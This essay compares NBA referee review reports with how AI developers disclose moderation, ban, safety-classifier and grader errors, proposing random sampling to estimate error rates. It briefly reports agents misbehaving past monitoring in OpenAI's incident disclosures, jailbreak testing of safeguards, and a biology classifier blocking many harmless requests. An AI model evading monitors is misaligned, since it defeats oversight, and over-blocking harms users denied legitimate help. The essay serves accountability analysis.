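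Fans want a verdict on the play that lost their team the game. In AI training, one mistaken score has almost no effect on a model, and random errors partly cancel out, but a grader that regularly prefers long answers will push the model in the same direction every time. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their effort on recurring errors, even if each looks trivial.

### Using the verdict against the rule

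Someone who reads why a classifier allowed a harmful request can try the same wording again at leisure, while a player who reads that contact was "marginal" still has to judge the next collision at full speed. Publishing verdicts on requests that were wrongly allowed is therefore riskier than publishing verdicts on requests that were wrongly blocked. Test reviews carry a milder risk, because they can reveal answers to questions that the tester wants to reuse. The developer's own staff are best placed to exploit verdicts on training grades, since they could make the grader perform well on the kinds of case that reviewers examine and neglect the rest.

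### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were the attacker's mother and 11-year-old brother, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account without telling the police.

CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed it had banned the account and that its staff had considered going to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and people then reviewed it. They banned the user but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral to the police. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT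 report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that some safety staff had wanted to alert the police.

In the NBA's terms, the ban was a call and the decision not to tell the police was a non-call. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today. The company has made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. By OpenAI's account, the decision was a correct non-call under the old rule but would be incorrect under the new one. A fair reviewer would apply the rule in force in June 2025 and say separately whether it was a good rule. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, but his apology doesn't settle whether the decision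 was correct.

#### Judging the decision after the attack

NBA reviewers know who won the game, but they can tell from the video alone whether Josh Hart fouled Stephon Castle. A judgment of "imminent and credible risk", by contrast, is partly a forecast, and a reviewer who knows that an attack followed will find it hard not to treat the attack as proof that the risk was obvious.

An invented example shows why it isn't proof. Suppose 1,000 accounts look equally worrying and two of the users will later attack someone. Reporting all 1,000 would send the police to 998 people who would never attack anyone. If the police could stop one in four of the attacks they were warned about, OpenAI would have to make 2,000 reports to prevent one attack. Reporting them all might still be worthwhile, but a reviewer who reads only the attacker's account never has to weigh that account against the others.

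One way to limit hindsight is to hide the outcome from reviewers and mix the attacker's account with others that the staff considered at the same time. The reviewers would decide which accounts met the old threshold, using only what OpenAI had in June 2025. That excludes a second account, which the company discovered after the police released the attacker's name. If the reviewers picked the attacker's account and few others, the decision would look much worse than if they picked half of the accounts or none.

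A developer can also be too quick to dismiss criticism as hindsight. Some staff reportedly wanted to call the police before anyone had been hurt, which is good evidence that the decision not to call was open to serious dispute at the time.

It is unclear whether a report would have prevented the attack. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented it (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). But Mother Jones reported that officers had already visited the attacker's home in 2023, and had at one point confiscated guns there and later returned them. (The attacker used different guns.) Given that history, the police might have taken a warning from OpenAI more seriously, or they might have treated it as one more warning sign and done nothing.

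Outsiders have had trouble examining the decision. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The company is also fighting the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*). A Mother Jones journalist has reviewed large parts of the history and described both accounts, but OpenAI would not tell him whether its systems ever flagged the second account. Survivors filed 30 lawsuits in one week, in addition to seven from victims' families (The New York Times, 2026), so the first detailed outside review may well come from a court.

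#### Eight months in which to reconsider

OpenAI could have reversed its decision not to call the police at any time between June and February, whereas a referee cannot correct a missed foul once the game ends. In her letter, sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its referral criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If the looser criteria were in force before the attack, reviewing old bans under them might have led OpenAI to report the account in time for the police to act. O'Leary gave no exact date for the change and did not say whether anyone had reviewed the old cases.

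## What AI developers disclose now about disputed decisions

OpenAI's decision on the Tumbler Ridge account became public only after the attack. For more ordinary decisions, outsiders depend on what developers publish by choice or because the law requires it, which is mostly totals, test results and selected cases. A reader who could count a developer's decisions under each of the NBA's four grades could work out how often the developer was right when it acted and how many cases it missed. Most of these disclosures allow a count for only one or two of the four grades, and some for none.

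### Anthropic's figures on bans

Anthropic (2025) began publishing totals of bans, appeals and reversals when it opened its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices. The first figures are in *Platform Security* (2025). The company updated them in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), with new editions in January and July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
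|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July-December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January-June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July-December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January-June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The overturn rate is reversals divided by appeals. If a ban is treated as a call, Anthropic more or less admitted about 42,000 incorrect calls in the first half of 2026 by reversing those bans. The bans in the other 356,000 appeals would count as correct calls if Anthropic had decided all those appeals by the end of June, but the totals don't show how many were still pending. The remaining 11 million bans never got a second decision. The figures also leave out accounts that Anthropic should have banned but didn't.

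#### Why 10.6 percent is not the error rate

The overturn rate describes people who appealed, and about 96 or 97 in every 100 banned accounts did not. To get an error rate, a reader would need to know how many of those silent bans were wrong. If Anthropic decided every appeal correctly and *e* is the share of unappealed bans that were wrong, then

wrong bans = 42,000 + *e* × 11.0 million.

| Share of unappealed bans that were wrong (*e*) | Wrong bans | Share of all bans |
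|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 152,000 | 1.3% |
| 10.6% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The published totals are consistent with every row. People with a good case probably appeal more often than people who know they broke the rules, which would put the true figure below 10.6 percent. But some wrongly banned users will move to a competitor instead of appealing, and a fraudster loses little by appealing.

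Even the 42,000 is a rough count of errors. Anthropic's own staff decide the appeals, and they may uphold some bad bans. They may also reverse some bans because of a user's later explanation, even though the bans were reasonable on the evidence at the time. Some appeals decided in January must also concern bans from December.

The jump between the last two periods is hard to interpret. Bans rose almost eightfold and appeals rose at a similar rate, but reversals rose 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned people more carelessly, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, which would be an improvement. The mix of reasons for bans may also have changed. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaches of its terms of service and for signing up from an unsupported location, but the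 totals do not separate these. Until August 2025 the Transparency Hub described bans only as enforcement of the usage policy, and since January 2026 it has also mentioned the terms of service and the list of supported regions. Either the later totals include bans that the earlier ones left out, or only the description changed.

The totals also count accounts rather than people, and one person can have thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a reseller of access to Claude that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Suppose a developer bans 100,000 real users, 5,000 of them wrongly, and then correctly shuts down a million fake accounts. The share of bans that were wrong falls from 5 percent to below 0.5 percent, although the developer's treatment of real users hasn't changed.

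A dispute from October 2026 shows why a breakdown by reason would help. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked users' accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents. Someone with a Russian passport may live in Berlin, so some of those bans could be wrong if the rule concerns where people use Claude. If it concerns nationality, the users are disputing the rule itself. The total of 11.4 million doesn't show how many bans were of this kind or how their appeals went.

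Anthropic breaks down one kind of decision by detection method, its reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house. It made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from matching files against known images and 2,018 from a classifier designed to detect new ones. Whether a file matches a known image is close to a question of fact, while identifying a new one requires judgement about material nobody has labelled before. With a similar split for bans, readers could at least see which appeals involved any judgement.

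### What European law adds

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on how they moderate content. AI developers must give more detail under the Act than they volunteer elsewhere, though only about some of their decisions.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai website features that fall under the Act. It includes links that an outside search provider blocks on Anthropic's instructions, as well as action against accounts. Anthropic treats the classifiers that check users' prompts as part of a separate set of protections, which also cover features outside the Act, so the report's counts probably don't include wrongly blocked biology questions. Anthropic also notes that the official forms don't always suit a service like Claude.

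OpenAI's report for 2025 covers more services. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions of ChatGPT built by users, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. The figures cover only EU users. They divide OpenAI's actions by type of violation, by how OpenAI found the violation and by what it did in response, and a separate part covers complaints. If OpenAI removes an item and also closes the account behind it, that counts as two actions. OpenAI also files warnings under "suspension", so the number of suspensions is larger than the number of people who lost access.

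The European forms also cover some non-calls, because anyone can notify OpenAI of content that it has left alone. If OpenAI then acts, its earlier inaction was roughly an incorrect non-call, and if it closes the case without acting, a correct one. This depends on someone noticing and reporting the content, and on OpenAI dealing with the report. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's form to report harmful answers from ChatGPT. The group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* says they heard back about only one of the 20. OpenAI may have read the others without replying, but a real user would not have known whether anyone there agreed with her.

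The Act also requires indicators of accuracy. In its report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that experts regularly check the work of its human moderators, and that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42 percent on an internal test, measured by the area under a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved a flag. In basketball, it is the share of whistles that were right, or CC / (CC + IC). Recall is the share of items deserving a flag that got one. In basketball, it is the share of plays deserving a whistle that got one, or CC / (CC + INC). The curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold for flagging, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect model.

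An improvement of 42 percent could mean a rise from 0.2 to 0.28, which would still be poor, or from 0.7 to 0.99, which would be nearly perfect. Without the starting point or the threshold that OpenAI uses, nobody can calculate an error rate for either kind of mistake from this figure.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not seem to publish worldwide totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 child-safety reports and several hundred government requests for data in the first half of 2026. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not its AI model, Gemini.

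Social networks and other platforms grant a far larger share of appeals than Anthropic does. The European Commission counted 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them. The difference does not show that Anthropic is three times as accurate, because different people appeal deleted posts and closed accounts, and each company sets its own standard of review.

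#### A database of single decisions

Online platforms must also send the Commission an entry giving the reason for each moderation action, and the Commission publishes these entries in a database. This sounds much closer to a Last Two Minute report. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed 630 million entries that eight large social networks submitted for the second half of 2025.

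The entries leave out the posts and any names, so a reader can't judge the decisions. The database lists decisions individually but doesn't mark them as correct or incorrect, and it has no entries for posts that platforms left up. The data is also uneven in quality. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period and had a median delay of about 31 days. TikTok sent nothing on 36 days. Some platforms described their moderation differently in the database and in their summary reports. If an AI developer published a long list of decisions, outsiders would need a way to check that it was complete.

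In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings stricter duties that it must meet by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The database is for platforms, so designation as a search engine may not bring ChatGPT's decisions into it.

### Fable 5's biology safeguard

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety classifier for biology blocked nearly everything on the subject, and flagged requests fell back to a less capable Claude model. The broad blocking was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company expected many false positives, and many occurred.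 Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the over-blocking as a running joke and notes that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to detail which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It reported that "in our testing" biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products. The kinds of request it says should now get through include interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology for a course. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback.

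An 85 percent fall in fallbacks is a fall in calls, and that total includes correct and incorrect calls. Here is an invented example with 1,000 fallbacks before the change and 150 after it, on the same set of requests:

| | Before | After, if nothing new slips through | After, if some of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that fall back | 900 | 50 | 90 |
| Requests that should fall back and do | 100 | 100 | 60 |
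| All fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| New misses | | 0 | 40 |

The headline figure is 85 percent in both cases, so a reader needs the number of misses to tell them apart. Anthropic did not publish that number. It wrote that it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on dual-use research content, which is useful for both medicine and weapons, but "generally" could mean 99 times in 100 or 80 times in 100.

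About a month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model, used the same number with a slightly different meaning. It says the biology safeguards fire 85 percent less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". This figure is about incorrect calls, whereas the August figure was about all biology fallbacks. Both may be roughly true, since a classifier that blocks almost all of biology will mostly block harmless questions. But readers still can't count the incorrect calls, because they have only a percentage change and no number to apply it to.

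The announcement treats cybersecurity in a similar way. It first reports 60 percent fewer false positives, and further down about 60 percent fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the drop comes from a rule change. Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, so blocking such a request, which used to be correct, would now count as an error. That part of the drop would have appeared even if the classifier had become no better at applying the rules. In the same way, the NBA could reduce the number of fouls called by legalising a kind of contact, even if its referees became no more accurate.

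Anthropic has used the term "false positive" in two senses. In the August post, it means harmless requests inside a "safety margin" that Anthropic blocks on purpose. In the technical document for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", and says separately that it will keep blocking some benign uses out of caution. Blocking a student's question about viruses could therefore be a false positive in the first sense but a correct application of a broad rule in the second. Anyone publishing a review would have to choose one definition or grade the classifier and the rule separately.

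Anthropic evidently has some of the missing numbers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that customers pay for a request if certain classifiers, including the biology classifier, stop it before Claude has begun to answer. Customers pay in these cases because these classifiers have the lowest false positive rates "as of September 2026". Somebody must have estimated the rates to rank the classifiers, but customers can't see those estimates.

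The same page is more useful to a user with a complaint, because it lists the subjects that cause a fallback. The user also sees a notice whenever a fallback happens. Anthropic at first kept another set of safeguards invisible but made them visible in June, as the blogger Simon Willison (2026) recorded. The classifiers also read files, search results and anything else given to the model, so the text that caused a block may be something the user has neither typed nor seen. Users can report a block they think is wrong with a feedback button, but Anthropic does not publish how many people press it or how often it agrees with them.

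#### Tests by outsiders

Independent testers have counted some fallbacks themselves. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes two examples. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ran Fable 5 on its set of ten tests before the launch and found that it fell back on roughly 8 percent of the tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported that the model refused nearly all of the firm’s biology and cybersecurity questions.

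Test questions of this sort are presumably harmless, so most of those blocks were probably false positives, and readers can use them as a rough count of incorrect calls. Both firms were trying to score the model, not audit the classifier, and had to decide what to do when a different model answered. Artificial Analysis kept the substitute's answers in the score, while Vals AI published one score that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Since the questions weren't attempts to build a weapon, the tests don't measure what the classifier lets through.

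The only evidence disclosed about misses, the harmful requests that safeguards let through, comes from attempts to break the safeguards. Anthropic commissioned two organisations to attack the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way round them serious enough to fall in its top category. Attacks by experts measure how hard the safeguards are to defeat on purpose, but not how many harmful requests get through on an ordinary day.

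### Human checks on AI graders

Developers have been more open about graders, at least for published tests. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 doctors wrote the criteria for grading the answers. A criterion might be that the answer tells the user to seek emergency care. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 decides whether each answer meets each criterion. To check the model's grading, OpenAI had doctors make the same decision on a large set of answers, and it released the doctors' individual verdicts.

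Anyone can therefore run the grader on those answers and sort the results into all four of the NBA's grades, treating "not met" as the call and the doctors' verdict as the review. The data include passes because OpenAI collected verdicts on them too, whether or not anyone had complained.

OpenAI summarised the agreement as a macro F1 score of about 0.71. This is the average of two fractions:

2CC / (2CC + IC + INC) and 2CNC / (2CNC + IC + INC).

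The first measures how well the grader and the doctors agree on failures, and the second measures the same for passes. Perfect agreement gives 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 at best. The same formula would give the NBA's referees 0.89 on the contact fouls in Guan and Zhou's 223 games. But the league's standard of review gives referees the benefit of the doubt, which the doctors did not give the model.

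Some of the gap between 0.71 and 1 comes from disagreement among the doctors. OpenAI scored individual doctors against their colleagues in the same way, and GPT-4.1 did better than the average doctor in five of the test's seven themes. This may mean that GPT-4.1 is a good grader, or that the criteria leave a lot of room for judgement. The individual verdicts are public, so readers can look for the criteria doctors disagreed on and needn't take the majority's view as the truth.

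In GDPval, a later OpenAI test from September 2025, people with professional experience compare a model's work with a human expert's. OpenAI reported that its automated grader agreed with the human judges 66 percent of the time and that the judges agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. The second figure is helpful because 66 percent alone looks worse than it is. But an agreement figure doesn't show whether the grader was too lenient toward the models or too harsh.

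These checks cover test grades, and developers have good commercial reasons to convince outsiders that test scores are meaningful. The graders that score answers in training have a larger effect on the models people use, but no developer seems to have released a comparable set of human verdicts on them. The training graders may be about as good as the public ones, but this is a guess, because their instructions and the answers they mark are different.

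### OpenAI's published incidents

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Of the AI developers' disclosures, these case reports are the most like the statements the NBA put out before 2015, because each describes a real event and the company decides which events to describe.

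If a monitoring system should have stopped a misbehaving agent and didn't, the case contains an incorrect non-call, even though the misbehaviour itself is not a decision by a grader or a classifier. Incorrect non-calls are the hardest grade to find elsewhere. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing these cases, because outsiders might never have found out about some of them.

A reader can still learn very little from the number nineteen, which could be every serious case or one in a hundred. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks that the agents carried out or the cases in which the monitoring worked. If the count doubles next year, agents may be behaving worse, or OpenAI may be looking harder and publishing more of what it finds, as with the NBA's rising count of missed fouls in 2015-16. Published examples can also give too favorable an impression. The evaluation group METR saw withheld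 examples when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in October 2026, and came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### The missing list

No AI developer seems to publish verdicts on individual decisions, including decisions not to act, from a set it declared beforehand. Each part of this practice exists somewhere. Anthropic reviews disputed bans and publishes how many it reversed, but not the individual cases. The European database lists individual live decisions but does not grade them. HealthBench contains graded cases, including those that passed, but they come from a test, and OpenAI chose them to check a grader, not to respond to complaints.

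Joining these parts would not always take much data. For Fable 5's biology safeguard, Anthropic could have biologists grade a set of stored requests under the August rules, run the June and August classifiers on that set, and publish how many harmless and dangerous requests each classifier blocked and allowed. Readers could then see how many harmless questions the rewrite unblocked and how many dangerous ones it let through, which they can't work out from the 85 percent figure.

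## Choosing which AI decisions to review

A developer whose classifier makes thousands of decisions a second can pay people to review only a tiny fraction of them. How the developer chooses those decisions heavily affects what readers can learn from the results. The cheapest method is to review the decisions users dispute, because users find the cases for free. Each review also answers someone who is waiting. But a report on these reviews can badly misrepresent the classifier even if every verdict in it is right.

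### What complaints leave out

In the United States, for example, the government funds private Medicare Advantage plans, mainly for people over 65. The insurers can refuse to cover a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns*, a report by the health department's Office of Inspector General, found that patients and doctors appealed only 1 percent of denials in 2014-16, but insurers reversed 75 percent of those appealed.

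The same office, the HHS Office of Inspector General, later drew a random sample. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), it had experts check 250 refusals of advance approval from one week in June 2019 and found that 13 percent of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That amounts to an estimated 1,631 of the nearly 12,300 refusals that week, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows*.

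The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because they cover different years, the appeals also include refusals to pay for treatment already given, and an insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has since sent a missing document. But the gap between 75 and 13 percent shows that an overturn rate can be much higher than an error rate.

Complaints also reveal almost nothing about misses, the harmful requests that a classifier lets through. Social media companies have the same problem with user reports. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Some users do not report such content because they were looking for it, and the estimated share correlates only weakly with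 the number of confirmed user reports.

### Drawing a better sample

The developer could instead pick cases at random, with a known chance of selection for each. It would start with a scope rule, as the NBA does, and fix it before the period begins. The rule would identify the classifier, the products and the dates, and define what counts as one decision. For example, it would specify whether a user's 30 rewordings of a blocked question count as one block or 30.

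NBA referees know when the last two minutes begin, so they could officiate them differently from the rest of the game. If a developer announced that it would review the first week of every month, its staff could likewise adjust the classifier for that week. The developer can avoid this by having reviewers draw cases at random from every day of a calendar quarter.

Reviewers can easily estimate how many blocks are wrong from a random sample of blocks. Misses, where harmful content was allowed through, are much harder to find because they are rare. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, ran a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which about 6 percent were toxic. The filter was right about nearly 95 percent of the comments but caught only a third of the toxic ones. To discover that from a sample,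 reviewers have to read comments that the filter passed, the great majority of which are harmless.

A request that scored just below the classifier's threshold for blocking is more likely to be a miss than one that scored close to zero, so reviewers can sample more of the passes near the threshold and fewer of the rest. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best version needed about half as many human labels as a simple random sample to reach the same precision. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested the idea on notes from a central bank's conversations with companies, taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands. The spread in estimates of the share of relevant paragraphs the model had caught fell from 0.034 to 0.014.

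The scores affect only which decisions are reviewed, and people still decide what counts as an error. A poor score therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues badly degraded the score in a simulation, the margin of error grew by 63 percent, but the estimates stayed right on average.

Reviewers still need the thin sample, because the classifier's most confident mistakes have low scores. A dangerous question disguised as a scene in a novel might score as low as a request for a recipe. If such requests had no chance of selection, no later calculation could correct for their absence. For this reason, Pinterest gives every item at least a small chance of being selected.

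Medical researchers measuring a test's accuracy often have to correct for patients who never had a definitive examination. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a common correction, which applies the disease rate among examined patients to unexamined patients with the same test results. This works if the choice of whom to examine depended only on those results. Choosing cases by complaint does not meet this condition, because wrongly blocked users are more likely to complain than rightly blocked users with the same score. A random sample does meet it, because the developer sets each case's chance of selection.

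Disputed cases still deserve an answer, and they can reveal kinds of mistake that nobody had thought of. The developer can list them in a separate part of the report, with their own totals, and include them in the random sample only if the draw picks them.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A classifier checks 1,000,000 requests in a quarter and blocks 20,000. Another 20,000 pass with scores near the threshold, and 960,000 pass far from it. Reviewers read 4,000 requests:

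| | Requests | Reviewed | Errors found | Each reviewed case stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | 20,000 | 1,000 | 300 wrong blocks | 20 | 6,000 wrong blocks |
| **Passed, near the threshold** | 20,000 | 1,000 | 50 misses | 20 | 1,000 misses |
| **Passed, far from it** | 960,000 | 2,000 | 1 miss | 480 | 480 misses |

Inverse-probability weighting gives each finding a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. A blocked request had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each wrong block in the sample stands for 20. A far pass had a 1 in 480 chance, so the one miss found among the sampled far passes stands for 480.

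The classifier therefore made about 6,000 wrong blocks and 14,000 right ones, and let through about 1,480 requests that it should have blocked. The share of requests deserving a block that got one is

14,000 / (14,000 + 1,480) = 90.4%.

Without the weights, the sample's 700 correct blocks and 51 misses would give 93.2 percent. Overall accuracy would be even more misleading, because the classifier classified 99.3 percent of all requests correctly, but one that never blocked anything would have classified 98.5 percent correctly.

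Now suppose the developer had reviewed only complaints. Users disputed 2,000 of the 20,000 blocks, and reviewers found 1,500 of those wrong:

| | Blocks | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disputed** | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% |
| **Not disputed** | 18,000 | 4,500 | 25% |
| **All blocks** | 20,000 | 6,000 | 30% |

A quarter of the wrongly blocked users complained, compared with fewer than 4 percent of the rightly blocked ones. The complaints-only report would therefore put the share of wrong blocks at 75 percent instead of 30 percent. It would also leave out three-quarters of the wrong blocks and all 1,480 misses. If half of the 500 rightly blocked users who complained had not done so, the reported share would have risen to 86 percent with no change in the classifier.

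### How far to trust the 90.4 percent

The estimate depends heavily on the one miss that reviewers found in their sample of 2,000 far passes. The share would have been 93.3 percent if they had found none and 87.7 percent if they had found two. A standard 95 percent interval for one miss in 2,000 runs from about 12 to 2,700 misses among all 960,000 far passes, so the share could be anywhere from 79 to 93 percent, before counting the smaller uncertainty in the other two groups.

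The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reached a similar conclusion about medical tests when there are few false negatives. Reviewing more far passes narrows the range, but slowly. If reviewers read 20,000 of them and found ten misses, the range would be between 88 and 92 percent.

A developer might prefer to keep its samples small. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) studied searches for relevant documents, where a miss is a relevant document the search did not return. He warned that people who evaluate their own searches have "a perverse incentive to reduce sample size", because a small sample may contain no misses. In the example, a sample of 200 far passes would contain no misses nine times in ten, and the developer would report 93.3 percent. The tenth time, a single miss would stand for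 4,800 misses, and the figure would drop to about 71 percent. The developer should therefore fix the sample sizes in advance and publish the confidence interval beside the estimate.

A margin of error can also refer to the wrong quantity. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of software that searches documents for lawsuits, complains that vendors advertise a margin of 2 percentage points when they mean only that they drew a random sample of about 2,400 documents. In the worked example, a simple random sample of 2,400 requests would include only about 37 that deserved a block, so the margin on the share of those that were caught would be closer to 10 points than 2.

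When misses are as rare as they are among the far passes, small mistakes by the reviewers can swamp the estimate. Suppose they wrongly fault one harmless request in 1,000. In 2,000 far passes they would report about two misses that aren't misses, and weighting would turn those into 960. Dobi and colleagues give the usual correction:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

where *f* is the share of harmless cases that reviewers wrongly fault and *r* is the share of real violations that they spot. If *f* were 1 in 2,000, the same as the measured rate in the example, the corrected number of far misses would be zero. The correction also needs a very precise value for *f*, which is hard to get. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used an AI model to find pregnant women in police reports of car crashes, warns that a corrected count becomes meaningless at about one true case in a thousand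 unless the labelling is almost perfect.

Having several people read each doubtful case is safer. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains that two people may label the same sampled post on Facebook or Instagram, with a third deciding if they disagree. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. A developer whose reviewers found no far misses could also publish an upper limit, reporting that there were probably no more than about 1,400 instead of suggesting that there were none.

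Developers can answer some questions without reviewing the far passes. Guan and Zhou cite earlier work on medical tests showing that researchers can compare two tests by examining only the positive cases. Suppose a developer runs an old and a new classifier on the same million requests and reviews everything that either one blocks. If the old one correctly blocked 14,000 and the new one 13,300, the new one catches 5 percent fewer harmful requests, regardless of how many both missed.

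### Keeping the reports comparable

Readers will mostly want to know whether a classifier is improving, and they can judge that only if the developer measures it the same way each time. The NBA's figures became hard to compare because the league changed which games qualified, how much overtime it covered and, apparently, whether it listed ungraded plays. European law does little to prevent similar changes in how AI developers measure their classifiers. As Wei and colleagues point out, the Digital Services Act requires accuracy figures but does not specify the measure or the data, so a company could choose whichever measure makes it look best.

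When rules have to change, the developer should publish the date of the change and grade one sample under both the old and the new rules. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's experts relabel a fixed set of posts whenever a policy changes, so that staff can see which verdicts the new wording has reversed. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 sampled blocks were wrong under the old rule and 380 were wrong under a new, more permissive one. The rise of 8 percentage points comes from the rule change, so readers should compare the next quarter's error rate with 38 percent.

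The developer should also commit to publishing a report for every period. Because game scores are public, Guan and Zhou could check that every qualifying game in 2015-16 had a report. Outsiders have no such record of a classifier's decisions, so the developer would have to announce the reporting schedule beforehand. If it failed to draw a sample one quarter, it should still publish a report explaining why, because selective release can hide a bad quarter and may change the decisions themselves.

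Reviewers won't be able to grade some cases, such as requests that are missing an attachment or are in a language no reviewer reads. The report should give the number of these cases so that readers can calculate a range for the error rate, as with unsettled cases, and notice if the number jumps.

The report should come out a fixed number of days after the period ends. A developer that could choose the date might hold back a bad report until it had a new model to announce. The NBA's reviewers originally had until 5 p.m. the day after a game, but experts would need longer to judge thousands of technical questions. Sixty days might be reasonable, as long as it applied to good and bad results alike.

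Rechecking should be just as even-handed. Pinterest staff treat a sudden rise in violations as suspect until they have relabelled the sample and experts have checked the cases that most affect the result. This makes sense internally, because labelling mistakes tend to inflate counts of rare events. In a public report, however, rechecking only bad news would bias the series in the company's favour. Reviewers should recheck a fixed share of all cases, including requests that they cleared.

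### The case for full-game reports

People in basketball have also argued about how much of a game the reports should cover. In December 2016 the league admitted that a Cleveland player had fouled the star Kevin Durant on the last play of regulation time on Christmas Day. Durant criticised the reports anyway. "What about the first quarter, second quarter, third quarter?" he asked, as quoted in theScore's *NBA VP*. Some teams were already asking for reports on all 48 minutes. In January 2017 Kiki Vandeweghe, a senior league executive, said that full-game reports would "probably" come, but nearly ten years later the league still publishes reports on only the closing minutes.

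NBC Sports' *Don't like two-minute report?* supported the existing reports but opposed longer ones, questioning the need to revisit a first-quarter foul and expose referees to more criticism. Ahmadian (2016), in *Some NBA Teams Want 48-Minute Referee Reports*, argued that the last two minutes of close games were a good enough sample. That sample represents whole games poorly, though it represents close finishes well, because it contains so many take fouls and excludes one-sided games.

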